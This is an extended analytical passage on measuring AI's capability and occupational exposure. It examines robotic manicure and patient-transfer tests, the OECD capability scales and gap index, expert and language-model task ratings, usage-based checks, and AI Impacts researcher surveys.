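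Segran (2026), in *Fast Company Features 10Beauty, Robotic Manicure Machine*, describes trying the machine in a shop near Boston. The brush barely touched the cuticles, some nails had bare gaps, and polish ended up on the skin, so a nail technician had to clean it up. The Daily Herald's *You can now get a manicure from a robot* (2026) reports that by July the machine's maker had pre-sold about 850 machines and cut the time for a manicure from 70 minutes to 42, but a technician still did the final touch-ups.

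The experts' 35% looks reasonable. 10Beauty's founders began in 2019 and expected to need two years, but it took four and a half before the machine gave one of them its first complete manicure. No such machine was ready when the OECD asked its question in July 2022. The instructions let experts count techniques that needed "reasonable advance preparation", but years of work by a company that has raised more than USD 70 million probably exceeds that. An expert who allowed for more years of development could still have defended a much higher rating.

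Another beauty treatment suggests that contact with the body does not rule out automation. In *They built exoskeletons for stroke patients*, Gerut (2026) reports that robots from the company Luum apply eyelash extensions and cut appointment times roughly in half. This is weak evidence about chemical waving, which requires a machine to handle far more hair.

Robots still cannot move a patient from bed to wheelchair as a nurse does, which is what most of the experts judged in 2022. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AIREC robot learned to move a mannequin from bed to wheelchair. It trained in simulation using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It earned rewards for keeping its arms close to the person and for following a rough path to the chair. In simulation, the robot handled bodies weighing 11 to 33 kg and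 coped with random pushes.

In the laboratory, however, the physical robot only replayed recorded movements, which sometimes failed. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person would take shoulder motors about 1.7 times as strong. They put the robot's maximum payload at about 35 kg, so it could not lift even the lightest patient in *CRAB-H*'s definition of the task, who weighs 40 kg. Japanese robots had transferred real people between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver helped with steps such as lifting the legs. AIREC needed no such help, but it lifted only a light mannequin.

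A demonstration like this is a direct but weak measure. *CRAB-H* would require force data from at least 20 complete transfers, and notes that even 20 without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. It would also require the robot to detect every one of at least 15 simulated losses of balance.

The experts' judgements about the office e-mail went out of date fastest. In July 2022, they considered writing concisely and suitably for the reader a moderate challenge for AI. ChatGPT appeared four months later, and experts told the OECD that it handled language more fluently and with more sensitivity to context than earlier systems. In February 2026, Segran mentioned Google's Gemini drafting e-mails as a familiar use of AI.

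Direct measures of related abilities also followed quickly. Staneva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Noever and Ciolino, who gave language models practice questions from 1,149 professional certifications. GPT-3 answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on 39% of the exams, and GPT-3.5 did better on many of them. These results are more relevant to the written dental questions than to the office examination, in which the candidate must find the right files, analyse the complaints and propose solutions to a manager by e-mail. Current models can write the e-mail, but even a well-written one would not pass if the analysis were faulty.

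The manicure and the transfer fit the prediction that experts disagree about tasks near the limit of what AI can do and agree about those well beyond it. The manicure divided the panel, and companies now sell a partial version of it. Most experts ruled out the transfer, which is still being tested on mannequins. These are only two of the 13 tasks, and the manicure may have advanced partly because a company saw a market for it.

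## Capability scales and the OECD's gap index

The AI Capability Indicators of June 2025 largely follow the advice that experts gave the OECD after its trial with McKinsey's scales. The indicators are nine five-level scales, covering abilities from language to robotic intelligence. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, while a system at level 5 could reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. In May 2026 the OECD used the scales to measure how far AI is from meeting the requirements of about 900 occupations.

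### Who wrote the scales, and from what evidence

According to the OECD, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed them, some looking at the whole framework and others at a single scale.

Each scale had its own authors. Fourteen people wrote the one for social interaction, and Christian Lebiere alone wrote the one for knowledge, learning and memory. José Hernández-Orallo, the most sceptical of the 12 experts who had rated the occupational tasks, co-wrote the scale for metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release.

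The scales are based on very different amounts of evidence. For vision, researchers sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, only three reached level 4, and none reached level 5. The researchers also judged 32 component abilities, using the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. They settled on level 3 as the highest level with robust performance. For knowledge, learning and memory, Lebiere judged systems mainly by what their design allowed them to store, retrieve and learn. The creativity scale had no comprehensive benchmark to draw on and relied on examples.

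The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the state of the art in November 2024:

| Scale | Rating | Main systems or evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o, at the lower edge of the level |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and Sony's AIBO social robot |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and logic |
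| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a 2017 game-playing system |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and AI agents |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | The sampled applications and component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in highly controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

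The OECD is inconsistent about how much of a level a system must master. According to the overview, a system must reliably have "most aspects" of the capability, but according to the methods chapter, AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of it. The experts put language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly, could not learn continuously and tended to present false information as fact. The models received a 3 because they had most of the other abilities at that level. Under the "all aspects" rule, they would have received a 2.

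The rating of 3 for creativity was also a close call. It depends on AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games, because the OECD rates language models at 2. For metacognition, the overview gives language models a 2, while the scale's developers put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3". The table shows only whole numbers, so readers cannot tell which ratings were close.

### One scale in full

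Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. In shortened form, its levels are:

| Level | Problems that AI can solve |
|---|---|
| 1 | Structured problems in precise terms, such as equations, schedules or simple diagnoses from test results |
| 2 | Problems stated in the standard concepts of a field, combining calculation with reasoning about space, time or change |
| 3 | Problems described in everyday language, including word problems in science or medicine, and social or ethical problems that someone has spelled out |
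| 4 | Problems that the system must first identify for itself in a complex social setting |
| 5 | Unstructured real-world problems that span several fields, involve social complexity and interact with other problems |

Problems higher on the scale are less structured and more social, but not necessarily deeper. A famous open question in mathematics, stated precisely, would be near the bottom, while noticing that a child is being bullied is at level 5.

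In 2024, planning programs and model checkers (programs that verify whether a design meets its specification) outperformed people on narrow level 2 problems. Language models could accept problems in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the OECD placed the kinds of problems they could handle closer to level 1. The experts considered even the preview of o1, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model, too brittle for level 3.

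### What a level means

All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD describes as an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. The lower levels cover what AI had already achieved, and the upper levels cover what remained. A 2 in both problem solving and manipulation therefore shows that AI has passed some of the steps that each team chose to describe, not that it is equally close to people in both.

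The teams also disagreed about the order of future progress. Critical evaluation of one's own knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale, but critical thinking appears at level 5 of the language scale, and the fix for hallucination at level 5 of the knowledge scale. Eliminating hallucination would therefore count as a middling step on the metacognition scale but as part of full human equivalence on the knowledge scale. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and says it may harmonise the scales in a later version.

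The human standard at the top level poses a similar problem because it varies between scales. In vision, level 5 means seeing as well as people do. In creativity, level 4 already mirrors the general population, and level 5 requires work on a par with that of world-class creators, such as an international bestseller. Most people would therefore reach the top level in vision but not in creativity. The OECD lists clarifying whether each scale refers to average or expert people as a next step.

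Some of the examples cast doubt on the order of difficulty within a scale. Level 4 of the knowledge scale includes household tasks and support for the elderly, while scientific research is at level 5. By 2026, AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, yet the runner-up in the BEHAVIOR Challenge still failed most of its attempts at simulated household chores. Pure mathematics may not need the real-time adaptation that level 5 describes, but in that case scientific research is too broad an example to mark the level.

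The examples on the metacognition scale are even stranger. At level 1, a robot has to cook a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and say how long it will take. At level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file with a name related to an eclipse and e-mail it to Jason. The ratings reflect only how much self-monitoring each task requires, so the order may be defensible. But someone who used the examples to judge how soon AI could do the whole task would probably get the order wrong.

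### From levels to occupations

*Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* set out the OECD's 2025 plan for comparing AI with jobs. Job experts would judge which capability levels a representative sample of occupations and tasks required. AI-based techniques and statistical inference would then extend their judgements to all the occupations and tasks in O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks, skills and abilities, and in its European counterpart, ESCO. The estimates of both AI's capabilities and job requirements would therefore rest on expert judgement, and most of the job requirements would be extrapolated from the sample. The technical report on the indicators also introduced an "AI Catch-Up Index" that linked the indicators to occupational data.

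The measure that followed in May 2026 is called the AI Capability Gap index. It applies to whole occupations, and the OECD may extend it to individual tasks later. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives these results for broad groups:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
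| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers and data entry keyers score at or near zero. Chief executives, firefighters, psychiatrists and judges are among the occupations furthest from current AI.

These figures are consistent with adding up the levels that AI lacks:

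*G* = Σᵢ max(0, *R*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ),

where *R*ᵢ is the level an occupation requires on scale *i* and *A*ᵢ is AI's level. This formula is inferred from the results, and the OECD's own may include weights or other adjustments. A plain average across the nine scales can be ruled out. Even a job that required level 5 on every scale would have a total shortfall of only 23 levels against the November 2024 ratings, or about 2.6 per scale, which is far below 6.4. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* also refers to a "total gap index", which suggests a sum.

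Teaching shows how the calculation works. In its 2025 plan the OECD tentatively rated one of a teacher's tasks, adapting methods and materials to students' needs and interests:

| Scale | Level required | AI's level | Shortfall | Shortfall if AI reached level 3 in problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
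| Total | | | 7 | 6 |

The total is 7 before counting the other six scales, which already exceeds the average of 5.8 for educational instruction as a whole. Adapting lessons may be harder than most of what teachers do, and the group probably includes less demanding jobs, such as teaching assistant. Still, the comparison shows that ratings depend heavily on whether raters are thinking of the hardest part of a job or a typical day.

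Raising AI's rating by one level on one scale lowers the gap by one for every occupation that needs more than the old level, and leaves the others unchanged. Borderline ratings therefore matter a great deal. If every office occupation needs at least level 3 in language, rating AI at 2 instead of 3 would have raised the average gap for office support from 0.8 to 1.8. The gap would also grow for most other occupations, so the ranking would change less than the scores. But the claim that AI already matches what clerks do depends on whether the experts rate its language ability at 2 or 3.

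### Treating levels as distances

Adding up shortfalls treats every step on every scale as equally large. But the scales only rank levels by difficulty, so the step from 2 to 3 in manipulation may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5 in language.

Suppose one occupation needs level 5 in language, where AI is at level 3. Another needs level 3 in both manipulation and robotic intelligence, where AI is at level 2. Both occupations have a gap of 2. Suppose also that each step takes three times as much work as the one below it, so that going from level 2 to 3 takes 1 unit of work, from 3 to 4 takes 3, and from 4 to 5 takes 9. Closing the language gap then takes 12 units, and closing the two physical gaps takes 2 in total. If physical steps are 20 times as hard as language steps, the physical gaps take 40 units instead, and the order reverses. The published scales are compatible with either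 set of numbers.

This could affect the results. Food preparation and serving has a gap less than half that of legal work, but the ZimaBlue robot model usually failed to prepare coffee, even in a simulated kitchen. A few missing levels in handling objects may represent many years of robotics research. On the other hand, a restaurant can redesign its kitchen around a machine more easily than a court can redesign a trial. The OECD makes a similar point about factories, where robots much less dexterous than humans still affect jobs because objects and surroundings can be standardised.

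Adding up the shortfalls can also hide a serious weakness in one capability when AI is strong in the other eight. Suppose AI falls three levels short of what an occupation requires in social interaction but meets its other requirements. AI could perhaps take over much of the work while a person dealt with clients. This occupation has a smaller total gap than one where AI falls one level short in each of four capabilities, and so slightly short in many parts of the job. The OECD's 2025 plan distinguishes full automation, where AI has every required capability, from cases where people supply what AI lacks. A single total makes that distinction harder to see, so anyone using the index should look at the nine separate shortfalls.

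Even a gap of zero does not mean that any existing system could do the job, because the ratings take the best performance on each scale from any system. AI's profile therefore combines a language model's command of text, AlphaZero's inventiveness and a factory arm's grip. Even the rating on a single scale, social interaction, combines the memory of GPT-4o, which has no body, with the physical presence of AIBO, which solves only simple social problems. The gap for a file clerk is at or near zero, but the job may involve finding a paper folder, reading it and putting it back, and someone would still have to build a machine that did all three.

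Wealth Professional nevertheless introduces the results as evidence that clerical workers face an immediate risk of displacement. That goes beyond what the OECD measured, and the article later notes that a zero gap does not automatically mean a job disappears.

### Ratings that are two years old

The OECD planned to first update the ratings in early 2026, but that year its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented the new exposure measure without revised indicators. The "current AI" in the May 2026 measure is therefore most likely AI as of November 2024, 18 months earlier. Some of the evidence is older. The tests of the metacognition scale used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released by March 2023.

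The ratings for reasoning are the most out of date. Language models only just met the standard for a 3 in language, partly because of an "inability to engage in well-formed analytical reasoning". GPT-6 Astra's computer-checked solutions to several of Erdős's conjectures show that this objection no longer holds for mathematics.

The current rating for problem solving is less clear. A precisely stated conjecture belongs at the lower levels of the scale, so even a major proof does not show that AI has reached level 3. Evidence for level 3 must come from problems in everyday language. GPT-4 did well on PISA's science questions in 2023, but the experts still chose a 2 the following year because they considered language models unreliable. The *CogToM* results show that AI's social reasoning remains uneven. A new panel could reasonably give problem solving a 3 based on results in mathematics and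 science, but these results would not justify a 4.

The physical ratings have held up better. To reach level 3 in robotic intelligence, a system would have to reliably perform multi-step tasks and collaborate with people. The systems in the BEHAVIOR Challenge are well short of that, and so is the AIREC care robot, which only replays recorded movements.

If AI has advanced by a level in reasoning but not in handling objects, the published index overstates the gap for desk jobs more than for manual ones. Wealth Professional reports that, in the OECD's results, a one-level advance in AI's cognitive capabilities would extend high exposure from clerical work to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. The OECD presents the measure as a guide to the next 5 to 10 years, but exposure may already be high in some of these occupations.

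## Extending a few expert labels to thousands of tasks

The OECD planned to have experts rate a sample of occupations and extrapolate to the rest, as economists have done for more than a decade. They work this way because O*NET lists over 19,000 tasks, too many for a small panel of experts to rate. The resulting estimates cover a whole economy, but most of the scores come from a rule learned from a few judgements, so an error in those judgements can spread to hundreds of occupations.

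### Seventy labels

The best-known example is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They read each occupation's O*NET description and labelled it 1 if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

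They then described every occupation by nine O*NET variables that stood for the main obstacles to automation. Three concerned physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces), two concerned creativity, and four concerned dealing with people. A classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from such variables, used the 70 examples to calculate a score *f* for each occupation. It turned the score into a probability:

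P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to 702 occupations and found that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which they called high risk. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. The average AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random occupation labelled 1 above a random one labelled 0, was 0.894. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier therefore reproduced the labels well, but the test could not show whether the labels were right.

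Such a test can reveal careless labelling but not a misconception that all the experts share. Suppose, for example, that half of the 70 occupations are truly automatable and that the experts get ten labels wrong, five in each direction. If the errors are random, even a classifier that perfectly separates the truly automatable occupations from the others will have an AUC of only about 0.86. But if the experts instead misjudge ten occupations of the same kind, the classifier can learn the mistake as a rule and achieve an AUC of 1. It will then apply that rule to similar occupations among the other 632, about 90 of them if the labelled ones are typical.

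Garment production may be a real case. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) notes that early automation studies often rated it as easy to automate and overlooked how hard it is for machines to stitch pliable fabric.

Choosing only clear cases also made the test easier, because the classifier had to predict only labels that the experts had found obvious. The doubtful cases were all among the remaining 632 occupations.

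Frey and Osborne also changed the meaning of the estimate. The experts' labels were about existing technology, but the paper describes the high-risk jobs as automatable over "perhaps a decade or two" and treats the probabilities as a rough timeline. A probability of 0.9 means that an occupation resembles those the experts labelled 1, not that machines will take it over sooner than an occupation with a probability of 0.6.

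Some of the underlying judgements now look wrong. Frey and Osborne expected creative work to resist automation for decades and used mathematicians as an example, but AI has since disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. They also named dexterity as a major obstacle, yet their high-risk occupations required more manual dexterity on average than the low-risk ones (36 against 22 on O*NET's scale). Robots still fail most attempts at simulated housework.

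Frey and Osborne found that low-wage jobs were the most at risk. By most newer measures, higher-wage jobs are more at risk, according to a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), *AI and jobs*. The results differ partly because Frey and Osborne considered robots and other machines, whereas many newer studies consider only generative AI.

### The exposure rubric

Many of the newer estimates build on a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, led by a team at OpenAI. They rated individual tasks and asked a narrower question than Frey and Osborne. They counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model would at least halve the time a worker needs for it, with no loss of quality. Some tasks are exposed with the model alone, and others only if someone builds additional software around it.

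*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains the three scores that follow. If *d* is the share of an occupation's tasks that are directly exposed and *s* the share that also need software, then

α = *d*, β = *d* + *s*/2, γ = *d* + *s*.

Eloundou and colleagues preferred β. Three imaginary occupations with ten tasks each show how much it can hide:

| Directly exposed | Exposed with software | Not exposed | α | β | γ |
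|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

All three have a β of 0.5. In the second, a worker with a chatbot could speed up half the tasks today, while in the third no task gets faster until someone writes the software.

A β of 0.5 also does not mean that AI could do half of the work. If the ten tasks in the first occupation take equal time and AI exactly halves the time for each exposed task, the worker saves 15% of the working day with the model alone and 35% with all the software. An occupation in which AI saved 45% of the time on every task would score 0, because every task would fall below the threshold.

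Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and more than half of tasks for 19% (cited in Shao, Zope and colleagues, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that these figures describe the technology of early 2023. Researchers still use them. For example, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026) takes its main exposure measure from GPT-4's ratings from the original study.

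### Workers, specialists and an AI assistant

The ILO's 2025 index starts from a much larger set of human judgements, the survey of 1,640 workers in Poland. Its scores then pass through several stages:

| Source of the score | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Workers' ratings | 2,861 |
| Labour-market specialists' review of the workers' averages | 608 |
| Two language models, reconciling workers and specialists | 608 |
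| The same models, extrapolating from similar reconciled tasks | 2,253 |
| AI assistant, for the full Polish list of tasks | 29,753 |

Each worker rated 35 tasks from a broad occupational group, such as managers or craft workers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gmyrek and colleagues excluded workers who mostly answered "don't know", which left 1,535 people. But the groups were so broad that, for 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. Half of those surveyed had never used generative AI.

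The workers gave welding an average score of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the index is meant to cover only generative AI. Some may have been thinking of welding robots. The sample question asks how much "artificial intelligence" can automate each task, and only the labels at the ends of the scale mention generative AI.

The specialists came from the ILO, the Polish labour ministry and a Polish research institute. Gmyrek and colleagues believe technologists tend to overstate what AI can do in workplaces, so they chose the specialists for their knowledge of work rather than of AI. The specialists lowered the scores for most manual tasks, including welding, which they put at 0.05. But they saw the workers' average before giving their own score, so their ratings are not an independent check.

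GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 then compared the workers' and specialists' scores, and each proposed a final score. To keep the models from automatically siding with the specialists, Gmyrek and colleagues described one group as having practical knowledge of the work and the other as having more theoretical knowledge. The final score for welding was 0.05.

The AI assistant that scored the remaining tasks is a language model with a long prompt. For each new task, it receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring examples, along with the 30 most similar tasks and their scores. Its average error on held-out tasks was 0.05 for those that specialists had reviewed and 0.07 for the others. These errors are small, but like Frey and Osborne's AUC, they measure how well a system reproduces earlier scores. Two language models helped set those scores, so the test partly measures how well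 one model agrees with others. Specialists reviewed only one in every 49 tasks on the full list.

The ILO's experience shows why people should check the results. Its 2023 index used scores from GPT-4, some of which reached 0.9 for clerical tasks such as taking minutes and scheduling appointments. After people had tried the technology at work for two years, Gmyrek and colleagues judged those scores too optimistic and lowered them. They reviewed 364 tasks by hand because their scores had changed by more than a quarter since 2023. Such a review catches suspicious changes but would miss any mistake that was the same in both years.

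In the final index, one in four workers worldwide has an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the most exposed group.

Shao and colleagues at Stanford University had people rate every task in their study instead of extrapolating. They recruited 52 AI experts, and at least two rated how far current AI could automate each of 844 tasks. As a result, the study covered fewer than half of the 2,131 tasks that met its criteria, all of which people do on a computer.

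Krippendorff's alpha for the automation ratings was 0.539, so the experts disagreed a little less than half as much as they would have by chance. This may be enough to tell groups of easy tasks from groups of hard ones, but an average of two ratings is not very reliable for judging any single task. Leaving out physical work removed many cases on which experts would easily have agreed.

### Language models as raters

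Rating tasks with language models costs so little that researchers can score far more of them than a panel of experts could. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job advertisements for *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*. They asked eight models what share of each task current AI could perform, and averaged the answers.

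For 71 tasks, the averages had a correlation of 0.894 with the mean ratings of 15 experts who develop or evaluate AI tools for the Civil Service. The experts agreed much less with one another (alpha = 0.361), and a typical expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.664 with the group's.

Averages correlate better than individual ratings because errors partly cancel out. Ledingham and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly splitting the experts into groups of eight and seven. The average of the eight models correlated at 0.87 with the group of seven, and the average of the eight experts correlated at 0.89. The models therefore predicted a human panel's ratings almost as well as a second human panel did.

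Models can also rate other features of tasks. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, had a model score 19,265 O*NET tasks by how much they involve producing something rather than judging it. The scores correlated at 0.81 with the average ratings of four people who had not seen the model's scores. This is good evidence that a model can interpret a task description, but knowing what a task involves is easier than knowing whether AI can do it.

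Exposure scores depend heavily on which model rates the tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had different models rate the same tasks using the same rubric. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. The share of occupations rated as high risk was 3% with one model and 51% with another. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to study employment in US counties, they found that exposure was linked to significant job losses using one model's ratings, but had a small positive effect that could have been due to chance using another's.

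These results are compatible with the high correlations in the Civil Service study, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If one model rated every task 0.3 higher than another, the correlation between their scores would still be 1. But Yin and colleagues found that the models' rankings of occupations barely agreed either, whereas Ledingham and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.87 for tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that the Civil Service prompt gave more guidance. In trials with one model, removing the numerical bands from that prompt lowered the scores by an average of 13%.

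Newer models also give higher scores. Ledingham and colleagues had older versions of two of their models rate 93,000 tasks again, and the scores were about 0.1 lower. The ranking of jobs also changed. The correlation between the old and new versions was 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies. An increase in exposure scores from one year to the next could therefore come from AI's progress, the change of model, or both.

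In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin recommends publishing the range of plausible estimates instead of a single number. This would at least show readers how much the estimates depend on the choice of model.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Much of the agreement between raters may simply be about which tasks are physical. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three recent models rate O*NET tasks, and each scored about 43% of them zero. The resulting measures correlated with Eloundou's β at about 0.91 to 0.92. Without the tasks that each model had classed as physical, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.43.

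For example, suppose two raters give 0 to the same half of the tasks because they are physical, and each independently gives the desk tasks in the other half random scores between 0.5 and 1. Their ratings would have a correlation of 0.93, even though the raters agree only that desk tasks are more exposed than physical ones.

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores*, reaches a similar conclusion using a different approach. He finds that Eloundou's scores largely reflect how much thinking a job involves. The scores have almost no correlation (−0.03) with an older measure based on the wording of AI patents. Nobody has validated either measure, so this doesn't show which one is right.

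Different models are also trained on much of the same text, probably including published studies of exposure, so their agreement adds little evidence, as with experts who have all read the same papers. Yin and colleagues call the approach "circular" because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach.

Both people and models usually rate a task from a one-line description, without having to try it. The Civil Service models' scores differed most on junior clerical tasks, which about half the models scored near zero and the rest scored high. Their explanations showed that they had interpreted the need for a person's physical involvement differently, just as the OECD's experts had pictured different settings for the same work.

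Giving the models evidence might help. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) had models base their ratings on retrieved evidence. The resulting scores were often lower than Eloundou's, but those for market research analysts were as high or higher. This method is likely to help least with neglected tasks, because there is less evidence about them to retrieve.

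Even perfect task ratings could give the wrong exposure score for a job if its task list doesn't match the work people do. When Ledingham and colleagues compared three task lists for economists, average exposure was 0.61 with the 12 tasks in the international classification, 0.53 with O*NET's 13 tasks, and 0.39 with the tasks in 2,818 vacancies. Most indices also assume that everyone in an occupation does the same work, but among the civil servants in their study, profession and grade together explained only 4% of the variation in task exposure. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) reduces the problem by using the tasks that individual workers report doing.

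### Comparing exposure with use

Records of how people use AI provide a check on the ratings that does not depend on a rater's opinion of what AI can do. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) matched conversations with the company's Claude models to O*NET tasks. Tasks with a β of 1 accounted for 68% of the use, and tasks with a β of 0 for 3%. If the share of tasks rated 0 is close to the 43% in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, people use Claude for them far less than that share would suggest. The ratings therefore contain information about where people find AI useful.

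The scores are much less informative about how much people use AI. Eloundou's scores imply, according to Anthropic, that language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones, but people use them for only some of these tasks.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares several sets of ratings with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure in 756 occupations. Eloundou's β correlates with that measure at 0.640. The best new version, which gives the rating model more context and calibrates its answers, reaches 0.686. But the two are practically equal when only the rankings of occupations are compared (0.701 and 0.702), so the new method did little to improve the order.

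Part of this correlation is built in. As Gan notes, Anthropic's observed exposure combines data on use with ratings of what AI can do, and those ratings come from Eloundou. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* warns that such a hybrid cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption. Ledingham and colleagues tried to avoid this overlap by measuring how closely the wording of each Civil Service task resembled the tasks people bring to Claude. They found a correlation of only 0.284 with their models' ratings, though similar wording is a crude sign that AI can do a task.

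Low use of AI for a task is weak evidence that AI cannot do it. Suppose a model could do a task well for 1,000 workers. If half have never tried generative AI, employers forbid it for half of the rest, and one in five of the remainder chooses Claude, only 50 will appear in Anthropic's data. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations in which workers most wanted automation accounted for just 1.26% of Claude use. Some of these occupations may employ few people, but the figure also fits the paper's suggestion that early users are not typical workers.

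High use doesn't prove ability either, because a conversation can end in failure. The users also change over time. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares different measures of use with official projections of US employment growth. Claude data from December 2024 showed no clear relationship. In data from February 2026, occupations with more use had significantly worse projected growth, while a measure from a survey of workers showed a strong relationship in the opposite direction.

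### Asking workers to judge the output

A more direct check is to run AI on the tasks and have experienced workers judge the results. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with relevant work experience rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A score of 7 meant the answer met the minimum requirements without editing.

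Across all models, 60% of the answers reached this standard. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. For tasks that take about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

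These direct measures cover far more kinds of work than the OECD's 13 examination tasks. They still depend on judgement, since an evaluator may overlook an error that would cause trouble later. They also don't test Eloundou's ratings exactly, because an answer that needs editing fails the study's main standard but could still halve the time a worker needs.

The main limitation is that Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-4 estimated a language model could speed up by at least 10%. The study can therefore show that AI fails at tasks GPT-4 considered suitable, but it would miss any neglected task that GPT-4 wrongly ruled out.

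This selection also affects comparisons between occupations. The success rate was highest in installation, maintenance and repair (69.0%) and lowest in legal work (49.8%). But the study included only repair tasks with a substantial written part and excluded purely physical work, so the repair figure does not measure whether a machine could do physical jobs such as replacing a boiler.

None of these checks covers the nurse's wheelchair transfer. A language model cannot lift a patient, so a rater using Eloundou's rubric would give the task no exposure, however good care robots became. Claude's records might include questions about how to do a transfer, but never the transfer itself. For physical tasks like this one, a low exposure score reflects the choice to rate language models and does not mean the task is far from automation.

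Researchers could address the neglected desk tasks fairly cheaply by running current models on a random sample of the text-based tasks that GPT-4 rejected. If the models failed at all 300 tasks in a sample, researchers could be about 95% confident that the models could do no more than 1% of the rest. If the models succeeded at many of them, the published exposure figures would be too low.

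## Surveys that ask when AI will be able to do a task

Exposure scores describe what AI could do at the time of the rating. People who plan degree courses or pension systems also want to know when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, and they often get dates from surveys of AI researchers. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has asked almost the same questions since 2016.

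### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts writes to people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, rather than choosing experts by reputation.

| Survey | People invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% |

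The surveys ask about concrete tasks as well as about AI in general. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) listed 32 tasks, from playing Angry Birds to writing a bestselling novel, and at least 24 people judged each one. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added seven tasks, including wiring a new house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Each person judged four tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task.

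A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, even if none would choose to. This definition is meant to stop respondents from treating a neglected task as a hard one. But it also makes some forecasts impossible to check, because if no lab tries, nobody finds out whether one could have succeeded.

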